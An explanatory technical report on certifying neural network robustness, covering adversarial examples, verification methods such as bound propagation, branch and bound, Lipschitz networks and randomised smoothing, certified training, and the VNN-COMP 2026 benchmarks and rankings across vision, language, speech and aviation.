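# Certifying neural networks in computer vision, language, speech and aviation

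## What does it mean to certify a neural network?

To certify a neural network is to prove, or to show with a stated level of confidence, that its output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier, for instance, takes the brightness of every pixel, returns a score for each class on a fixed list ("cat", "stop sign"), and predicts the class with the highest score. A training procedure sets the function's internal numbers, often many millions of them, from examples. Most work on certification concerns image classifiers. The literatures on networks for language, speech and aviation are smaller and reflect the different inputs and requirements of each field. In aviation and other regulated industries, "certification" also has an older meaning, a public authority's decision to allow a product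 into use.

### Why passing tests is not enough

The demand for proofs grew out of a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would alter a network's prediction. For every network and image they tried, they found a change too faint for a person to notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples. The best-known one, a photograph of a panda, comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

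Goodfellow and colleagues showed how small changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect, using a unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 inputs, weights averaging 0.01 in size and ε = 0.007, the sum grows by 10.5, although no single input changes noticeably.

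Random noise does far less damage, because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues had already compared the two on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added noise so heavy (a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1) that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Crafted changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Testing with random noise will therefore miss the inputs that cause the worst failures.

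Testing every possible input isn't feasible either. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a test covers one input, not the whole admissible set. These sets are enormous. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and if each pixel may go up one brightness level, go down one or stay the same, a single digit has 3⁷⁸⁴ versions, roughly 10³⁷⁴.

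A better tester runs an attack, a program that searches for adversarial examples, usually by following the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the error). A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one shows only that this particular search didn't find any. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, none of which came with a proof. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attack, although adversarial examples still existed. Searches that worked around this problem broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The paper also points out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas defending it means showing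 that no attack can succeed.

Newer models are also vulnerable. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, had seemed to withstand targeted attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) describes a better way to search for such changes. Qwen3-VL named the content of a different image, confirmed that it was present and denied the original content in 38% of image pairs at the same limit. Attackers may not need a new method, since *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that long-known techniques misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models.

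### Writing down what to prove

A proof needs an exact statement, and "recognises cats correctly" is too vague. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) observes that people use deep learning for such tasks because nobody can define them mathematically. But one can exactly state a narrower property that a good network should have.

Such a statement is a specification. It consists of a set X of inputs and a condition ψ on the outputs, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call the precondition and the postcondition. A network f satisfies the specification if

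ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute this for a given network. To refute it, the verifier needs only one counterexample, an x in X for which ψ fails. Adversarial examples are counterexamples to one kind of specification.

For an image classifier, X is usually a perturbation set: all altered versions of one input that lie within a distance ε of it, the radius. Measuring distance takes a norm, which assigns a size to the change δ = x′ − x. Two norms dominate the literature:

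- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|), the largest change to any one pixel.
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the straight-line length of the whole change.

The same radius allows different changes in the L∞ and L2 norms. An L∞ radius of 1/255 around the MNIST digit lets every pixel change by up to one brightness level. Changing all 784 pixels by one level produces a change with an L2 size of √784/255, or 28/255. But an L2 ball of radius 28/255 also contains an image in which one pixel changes by 28 levels and the rest stay fixed. Small balls in either norm are unlikely to contain the same photograph rotated by a few degrees, which a person would hardly consider a change.

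With a norm chosen, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define robustness at a point. A classifier f is ε-robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A proof of this statement is a robustness certificate for x at radius ε.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every specification one way or the other and never has to answer "unknown". Authors word completeness differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it answers "true" whenever the specification is true. On that wording even an attack qualifies: let it answer "true" each time its search finds nothing, and it will never overlook a true specification. It is not sound, though, which is exactly the trouble with relying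 on attacks. A program that always answers "unknown", on the other hand, is perfectly sound and of no use to anyone. (Soundness here concerns the network as a mathematical function. The rounded arithmetic of a real computer is another matter.)

Unsoundness is much the worse fault, and the field's yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), scores it that way. Each problem consists of a specification, a network and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores as 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer, so one false proof cancels the points from fifteen correct results.

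Completeness costs computing time. Settling hard specifications within a reasonable budget often remains infeasible, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), so in practice some inputs stay undecided. This affects how one should read the field's standard score, certified accuracy: the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which there is also a certificate at a given radius. Suppose a researcher runs an attack and a sound verifier on 100 test images at some fixed ε, with these results:

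| Images | Prediction | Result at radius ε |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | correct | proof of robustness |
| 12 | correct | neither proof nor counterexample |
| 25 | correct | counterexample |
| 5 | wrong | counterexample |
| 3 | wrong | proof of robustness |

Ordinary accuracy is 92% and certified accuracy is 55%. Accuracy under attack is 67%, because the attack failed on the certified 55% of images and on another 12% that the network classified correctly. The share of images on which the network is both right and robust therefore lies between 55% and 67%. A stronger verifier might raise the lower figure, and a stronger attack might reduce the upper one, with no change to the network. So a low certified accuracy does not by itself show that a network is fragile, since, as Brau and colleagues note, a model can be hard to fool and still offer no way to prove it.

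### Stable is not the same as correct

The three images in the last row of the table each have a valid certificate, which proves that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the image's neighbourhood. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require the true answer at the moment of use, and no current method comes close to supplying it. Some definitions, such as Kwiatkowska and Zhang's, require every x′ in the ball to receive the true label y, not merely the label that x receives. This works on a test set, where someone has already supplied y, but not on a new photograph.

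Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, which may not be the distance to the nearest error. If the input is already an adversarial example, the nearest change of class could be a return to the correct one. In their extreme case, a classifier that assigns the same class to every input can be certified at every point, yet it gives its users no information. They conclude that current certificates may amount to "more security theater than actual security".

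That verdict is fair against anyone who treats a certificate as an attack detector, but it is too harsh on the narrower use. If the original input was clean and the network classified it correctly, no attacker who stays within the radius can change the answer, even with a method that nobody has invented yet. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but they object that users cannot tell from the certificate whether the input was clean.

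### One input, a region of inputs, a system over time

ε-robustness is a local property. Each certificate covers the surroundings of one input, so certificates for 10,000 test images cover 10,000 small islands, and tomorrow's image will generally fall outside all of them and need a certificate of its own. One could ask for a global property instead, which relates several runs of the network to one another, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) does. The obvious version asks too much. If any two inputs within ε of each other had to share a class, one could walk from a cat to a dog in steps shorter than ε and the label would never change. Cullen and colleagues describe a version that lets the classifier abstain, so that a band of "no answer" at least ε wide separates the classes.

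When the inputs are physical quantities, a specification can cover a whole region without a reference input. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers compressed its large table of rules into small neural networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, quote a specification that requires the network to order a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Here X is a range of distances, angles and speeds. The condition ψ also requires more than stability, because engineers know enough about the situation to specify which outputs would be wrong.

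Even so, one correct advisory does not keep two aircraft apart. The advisory moves the aircraft, the movement changes the next input, and the network runs again. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, treat this as a closed loop. If f is the network and P the physics, the state at each time step follows from the one before:

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ, f(xₜ)).

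Safety is then a property of entire trajectories. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines a system as safe over T steps if every starting state leads to the goal set at some step and no trajectory meets the unsafe states at any step. Small errors in the bounds can accumulate from step to step, and the verifier has to account for the physics as well as the network. Bak and Tran state that satisfying properties of the network alone does not prove the system safe. When they analysed the ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop, they found collisions, even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight.

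### Certainty, and certainty up to a stated confidence

Certificates are either deterministic proofs or probabilistic guarantees that hold with a stated confidence. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that verifiers give deterministic certificates and randomised smoothing gives probabilistic ones. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes a vote and derives a certified radius from the margin of the vote. Because the method estimates the margin from a sample, an unlucky sample can yield a radius that is too large.

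A certificate's confidence level describes the reliability of the sampling used to compute it. If each certificate has a confidence of 99.9%, the chance that its sampling went wrong is at most one in a thousand, so among 10,000 certificates one should expect no more than about ten bad ones. Where the sampling went right, the guarantee covers every point within the radius, so the remaining 0.1% is not an attacker's chance of success. The guarantee is also much stronger than a claim that 99.9% of the altered images are safe, since random sampling seldom finds adversarial examples and an attacker needs only one. Higher confidence requires more computation.

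### A certificate and an approval

Ladner and colleagues begin their competition report by calling formal guarantees "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical applications. By certification they evidently mean an authority's official decision, and they treat the proof as a requirement for it. Calling the proof a certificate and the decision an approval avoids confusing the two.

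A certificate shows that one network meets one specification, and anyone with the network and a suitable verifier can check it again. Approval of a product, by contrast, rests on the judgement of a body with the legal power to refuse it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang assume that safety assurance needs regulated processes and accountable people, and they present verification as a tool for use within those processes. Among other things, people must still judge whether the specification is adequate. For example, a verifier might prove that a runway detector tolerates a 2% change in brightness, but the proof is not much use until somebody has determined, from actual winter conditions, whether 2% is enough for a winter approach at dusk.

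## How is a certificate computed?

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to certify by hand, and it already shows where the main methods differ. Let its output be

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Most networks in this literature alternate layers of weighted sums with layers of ReLUs. The margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class, so the network is right whenever m is positive. At the input (1, 0.5), m = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

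Now suppose each input can move by up to 0.3, so the allowed inputs form an L∞ ball of radius 0.3. Then x₁ lies in [0.7, 1.3] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.8], and the specification is that m > 0 everywhere in this box.

### Bound propagation with intervals

The simplest verifier passes the box through the network one layer at a time, keeping a lower and an upper limit for every value. Here x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.9, 2.1], which ReLU leaves unchanged because the whole range is positive. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.1, 1.1], which ReLU turns into [0, 1.1]. Taking the smallest first term and the largest second term gives m ≥ 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. Because this lower limit is below zero, the verifier cannot prove that m is positive.

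There is no counterexample either. The sum falls to 0.9 only when x₁ = 0.7, and the difference rises to 1.1 only when x₁ = 1.3, so no single input does both. Interval arithmetic does not account for the two neurons sharing their inputs, and in a deep network the lost precision accumulates from layer to layer. The bounds are still sound, though, and they are fast to compute, taking about as much computation as running the network twice.

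### Bound propagation with straight lines

A tighter method keeps every neuron tied to the inputs by a linear formula. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, distinguish three cases for a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the output is simply z. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is "unstable": its graph bends inside the range, and the verifier encloses the bend between two straight lines,

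αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

Only the second ReLU of the example is unstable, with l = −0.1 and u = 1.1. Since m subtracts this ReLU, a lower bound on m needs the upper line, which is about 0.917(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Substituting it gives

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.917(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) = 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092.

A linear function on a box is smallest at a corner. Here that corner is x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where the right-hand side is 0.35. So m is positive throughout the box, which proves the specification. This bound is better than −0.2 because the x₁ terms nearly cancel once both neurons appear in one formula.

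In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced this scheme under the name CROWN and extended it from ReLU to smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. The verifier can tune the slope α of the lower line by gradient steps, and the result stays sound because every permitted slope gives a true bound. In the example, the upper limit on m is 2.1 with α = 0 and 1.6, the true maximum, with α = 1.

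Zonotopes achieve something similar by writing each value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that run from −1 to 1 (x₁ = 1 + 0.3e₁, say), so neurons that depend on the same input stay linked. The usual zonotope method also gives 0.35 on this example. A star set adds linear inequalities on the shared variables, so it can describe exactly the part of a set that lies on one side of a ReLU's bend. Among the tools that Ladner and colleagues compared in VNN-COMP 2026, CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, and NNV and nnenum use star sets.

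A linear-programming solver can also process the linear constraints for all neurons at once. Semidefinite programming captures quadratic relations between neurons and usually gives tighter bounds, but it requires much more computation. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) point out that a sound verifier never certifies a fragile input, however loose its bounds, so a user can run several verifiers and accept a proof from any of them. On one MNIST network, they ran a linear-programming method first and a semidefinite one only on the inputs left over. This took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the semidefinite method alone. The share of inputs certified also rose from 22% to 36%, because the semidefinite solver often failed to converge.

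### Branch and bound

The remaining gap between 0.35 and the true minimum comes from the straight line over the bend. Splitting the box at the bend removes it:

- Where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the second ReLU passes its input through, so m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4.
- Where x₁ − x₂ < 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, so m = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9.

The minimum over the whole box is therefore 0.4, and the network reaches it at x₂ = 0.2.

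Branch and bound repeats this step as needed. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem in two and bounds each half. It discards the halves it can prove and splits the others again. If it finds an actual input with m ≤ 0, it reports a counterexample. Once it has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear on each piece and a linear program can decide each piece exactly, so the method is complete. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that an earlier complete verifier, Reluplex, fits the same scheme. Reluplex tries to repair violated ReLU constraints one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two phases when repair fails.

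Splitting helps most when the verifier remembers which half it is in. The bound of 0.9 above ignores the condition x₁ < x₂. Linear-programming solvers take such conditions into account but run slowly and gain little from graphics processors. The verifier of Wang and colleagues folds the condition into the linear bound instead. In this half x₁ − x₂ is negative, so adding a positive multiple of it can only lower the total:

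m ≥ x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂), for any β ≥ 0.

With β = 0 the bound is 0.9. Setting β = 1 turns the right-hand side into 2x₁, which is at least 1.4, the best possible bound for this half. The verifier uses gradient steps to search for good values of β on many subproblems in parallel. Wang and colleagues measured it running up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programming.

Their tool, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP in 2021 and again in 2026. In the main track of the 2026 contest it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 of them by proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that runs an attack and then linear bounds with tuned slopes but never splits, proved 544. The gap suggests how much splitting adds, though it somewhat understates what linear bounds can do, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN could already prove. Vibecheck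 came second with 3,108 problems settled. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, which shows that a competitive verifier no longer takes years to write.

The drawback is the number of pieces, which can reach 2ᵏ for a network with k unstable ReLUs. Even the small ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs. Good bounds can let the verifier discard most branches early, but this isn't guaranteed.

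### Why complete verification is NP-complete

Complexity theory gives reason to doubt that anyone will find a method that is both complete and always fast. A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly, and it is NP-complete if a fast method for it would also yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

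*Reluplex* (2017) contains the standard argument for ReLU networks. Checking is easy, because anyone who is handed a supposed counterexample can run the network on it once. To show that finding one is hard, the paper turns 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. The clause then becomes a single ReLU:

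y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

This y is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 if none is. A final layer adds the y values of all n clauses. The total reaches n exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula, so a verifier that can decide whether the total always stays below n can also solve 3-SAT.

The argument still has a gap, because a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. *Reluplex* tries to exclude these inputs by computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε and requiring a result between 0 and ε. As printed, this does not work, because at x = 0.5 the expression is 0, which meets the requirement. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) requires x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which closes the gap because, for x between 0 and 1, it holds only at 0 and 1. VNN-COMP also uses the construction to catch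 faulty verifiers, by including 100 networks built from formulas with known answers.

Searching for a counterexample is NP-complete, while proving that none exists is coNP-complete and no easier in practice.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, provided there may be many layers. The proof encodes all the truth values of a formula as the digits of one number, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, and successive layers extract the digits one by one. An extra block of layers outputs zero only close to numbers of that form, which prevents other inputs from passing as solutions. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, but its difficulty for widths of two and three is still unknown.

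These worst-case results concern networks constructed to be hard to verify. They do not prove that a trained image classifier is hard to verify, and the competition results show that many specifications are not. The worst-case results still explain why complete verifiers run with a time limit and leave some inputs undecided.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

One can avoid the search altogether by limiting how fast the output can change. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most by which it can amplify a change in its input. For the margin this means

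|m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

If the margin m has Lipschitz constant L, an input x must move by at least m(x)/L before the margin can fall to zero, so R = m(x)/L is a certified radius.

An upper limit on L comes from multiplying the constants of the layers. In the L2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The first layer of the example turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), which stretches every vector by √2. ReLU never stretches anything. The last layer subtracts one number from another and stretches by at most √2. The product is √2 · 1 · √2 = 2, and with a margin of 1 the certified L2 radius is 1/2 = 0.5. Here that is exact, since moving x₂ from 0.5 to 0 brings the margin to 0. (For a network that returns one score per class, Brau and colleagues divide the gap between the top two scores by √2·L, with L the constant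 of the whole list of scores.)

This certificate also covers the original box, whose corners lie 0.3√2, or about 0.42, from the centre. The corners are this close because there are only two inputs. With d inputs, the corners of an L∞ box of radius ε lie ε√d from the centre. The small colour images in CIFAR-10 each consist of 3,072 numbers, so an L2 certificate for one guarantees an L∞ radius about 55 times smaller than its L2 radius. Lipschitz certificates are therefore most useful for L2 perturbation sets.

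The answer was also exact only by luck. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and leaves x₂ unchanged, and the next multiplies the first value by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. Together they return the original input, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the two norms is 10. Such mismatches accumulate in ordinary trained networks, and Brau and colleagues say the resulting estimate is typically far too pessimistic.

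The remedy is to build the network so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Designers add a penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards one that preserves lengths, compute the weights by a formula that guarantees the limit (dividing a matrix by its spectral norm, for instance), or use a training algorithm that keeps the weights within the limit at every step. The penalty alone does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant L of 1. The designers must then train for large margins, because a network with L = 1 and tiny margins has certificates that are valid but too small to be useful. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56, a standard image network, has a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in L2 norm reduces it to zero. A Lipschitz-bounded network certifies a radius of about 0.24.

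Computing a certificate then takes a single run of the network, and the certificate holds with certainty. However, this approach restricts the choice of functions and building blocks. For example, the attention layers that language models depend on have no finite Lipschitz constant in their usual form.

### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing puts no condition on the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g, by the vote among noisy copies. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ on every input value, and g predicts the class that f returns most often. If f returns this class with probability p > 1/2, then g gives the same answer everywhere within the L2 radius

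R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If the runner-up's probability is known to be at most q, the radius improves to (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

In the example, the margin near (1, 0.5) is positive as long as x₂ is positive. With σ = 0.25, noise makes x₂ negative only if it pushes x₂ more than two standard deviations below its mean. So p is about 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2, and R is about 0.25 · 2 = 0.5, the same as the Lipschitz radius.

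An attacker who moves the input by δ moves the centre of the noise cloud by δ. The proof assumes only that f gives the top class a share p of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst such f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that f, the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p keeps at least this share. No larger radius can be proved from p alone. In the example, the certified radius is almost as large as the true one because the boundary near the input is flat. Brau and colleagues point out that the result is a Lipschitz certificate, because Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance as the input moves, so R is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant.

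Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, because that would mean summing over every possible noise pattern. The certifier instead estimates p from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true p in at most, say, 0.1% of samples. If 977 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the top class, the bound is about 0.958, and the certified radius is 0.43 rather than the 0.50 that p = 0.977 would give. With the same share of 100,000 copies, the bound is about 0.976 and the radius 0.49. Even if all 1,000 copies receive the top class, the bound is only about 0.993, which caps the radius at about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies, all in the top class, the cap rises only to 3.8σ.

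Those repeated runs are one drawback of smoothing. Another is that the certificate applies to g, not f, so anyone who relies on it must also use the vote to make predictions, which again requires sampling. More noise gives larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. The advantage of smoothing is that it works on networks of any size and design, as long as f still classifies well under noise.

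### Training networks to be provable

Verifiers often fail on networks that were not trained to be verifiable. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks run during training, does not solve this. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that it produces networks that withstand attacks well but are complex and hard to verify. Each attack finds one bad input in the perturbation set, which may not be the worst, so the error that training reduces may be lower than the worst-case error.

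Certified training instead reduces an overestimate of the worst-case error. Each step computes bounds on the outputs over the whole perturbation set, calculates the error that the worst values within those bounds would cause, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The true worst-case error can't be higher than this figure. Oddly, interval bounds, the crudest kind, have worked best here. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that these bounds are loose on networks in general, but that a network trained on them adapts until they become tight.

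In the example, the margin m equals 2·ReLU(x₂) wherever x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0. The original formula adds x₁ and then subtracts it, and interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation. Applied to the shorter formula, interval arithmetic gives exactly 0.4. Training on interval bounds favors weights that compute the margin in the shorter way.

Training with interval bounds also penalises useful functions that intervals bound loosely, which lowers accuracy. Training usually begins with a very small perturbation set and enlarges it gradually, because the bounds would otherwise dominate training. Newer methods also make the training objective less strict. SABR propagates only a small box around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the interval-based error and the error under attack. SABR's training bound is not sound for the full perturbation set, but the certificate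 is still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained with MTL-IBP, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images each and with 1,000 seconds per image for the verifier:

| Network | L∞ radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
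| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Conventional training gets well over 90% of these images right, so training for provability lowers ordinary accuracy by around ten percentage points at the smaller radius and more than thirty at the larger. The time limit may be why the wide network looks less robust than the narrow one at 2/255. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would be ahead, at 74.6% against 72.6%.

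More tuning recovers some of the loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* compared methods over many settings instead of one, and found better combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier papers had reported. At 8/255, however, plain interval training from 2018 is still competitive with its successors. Verifying the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours, although a limit of 100 seconds per image would have led to the same conclusions in 227 hours.

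The same paper gives reason to doubt the published scores. Researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings by results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. In the paper's experiments, every method scored worse on the test set when settings were instead chosen using a held-out fifth of the training images. Some of that drop may be due to having fewer images to train on.

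## Which application domains are studied, and why does vision dominate?

Research on certified training mostly uses small photographs and handwritten digits. VNN-COMP covers a wider range of problems, and its 2026 edition comes closest to a full survey of what people try to verify. Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related problems, and the teams that enter verifiers vote on it. According to Ladner and colleagues, a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. The 2026 vote produced 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones.

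Ladner and colleagues group the benchmarks by type of network. This report groups them by application below, and others might divide them differently.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Problems (regular track) | Hours allowed (regular track) | Largest network (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 12 | 1,168 | 60.1 | 138 million |
| Aviation | 6 | 308 | 27.0 | 1.8 million |
| Language | 1 | 1,080 | 6.0 | 4,000 |
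| Speech | 1 | none | none | not listed |
| Control, power grids, computer systems, malware | 6 | 505 | 22.6 | 37 million |
| Synthetic or mixed | 4 | 312 | 16.6 | 67 million |

A few of the domain assignments are debatable. The speech entry is classified only by its name, smart_turn_multimodal, which suggests a network that decides when a speaker has finished. One aviation benchmark involves steering a taxiing aircraft from camera images, so it could count as vision. One control benchmark involves flying a small simulated drone, so it could count as aviation. Vision would keep its lead under any of these changes.

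### Benchmarks, problems and hours

Vision accounts for 40% of the benchmarks and language for 3%. Their shares of the problems in the regular track are almost equal, at 35% and 32%, because a single language benchmark, safeNLP, supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 problems.

Those problems are small, though. Each has a time limit of 20 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a CIFAR-100 image, and the safeNLP networks have only about 4,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 138 million in the largest vision network. Language's share drops to 5% when measured by the computing time the organisers allow, compared with 45% for vision and 20% for aviation. Computing time is probably the fairest of the three measures, since it reflects both the number of problems and how hard the proposers expected them to be.

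A count of published papers by domain would be useful, but literature reviews select papers in ways that distort it. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, searched four digital libraries for work from 2020 to mid-2025 and kept 46 of 916 papers. Their search required a term such as "safety-critical" or "mission-critical" and a mention of testing or traditional verification, and they excluded cybersecurity. These criteria suit their question of where formal methods have helped make machine learning safe. But a paper on provable CIFAR-10 classifiers may contain none of these terms, so the sample probably understates the share of vision.

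### The 2026 ranking

The organisers run every verifier on cloud machines of equal cost. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a perfect total across the regular track's 24 benchmarks is 2,400. Despite its size, safeNLP therefore counts for only one twenty-fourth of the total, while the track's 11 vision benchmarks together count for nearly half.

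α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 points. Vibecheck, mostly the work of an AI coding agent, came second with 2,278.6, far ahead of PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5). In the extended track α,β-CROWN scored the full 600 points and vibecheck 574.

α,β-CROWN's winning margin in the regular track came entirely from vision. It scored about 73 points more than vibecheck on the vision benchmarks and about 8 fewer on the others. More than half of the vision lead came from one traffic sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and vibecheck found 22. A different mix of domains could have changed the order at the top.

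Because the scores are relative, they also depend on which other tools compete. On a benchmark of small vision transformers (networks built from the attention layers that language models use), a tool called ACT, which placed tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems. That reduced α,β-CROWN's score for its 123 proofs to 61.5 points. No tool found a counterexample to any of the problems, so the contest could not test ACT's proofs.

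### What people verify in the smaller fields

Operators of a power grid must repeatedly decide how much each generator should produce, a calculation known as AC optimal power flow. A neural network can predict the answer quickly, but its prediction may break physical limits. The benchmark ml4acopf therefore concerns the worst violation that can occur when demand varies around a known case. The limits are of four kinds:

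- The power entering each node of the grid equals the power leaving it.
- The flow on each line stays within its thermal limits.
- Each generator stays within its output range.
- Voltages stay within their permitted range.

α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 specifications and refuted 6. The proofs say less about real grids than these numbers suggest. The proposers concede that their variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws, and they adjusted the tolerances according to whether a simple attack could break them, which is not how a grid operator would choose a tolerance.

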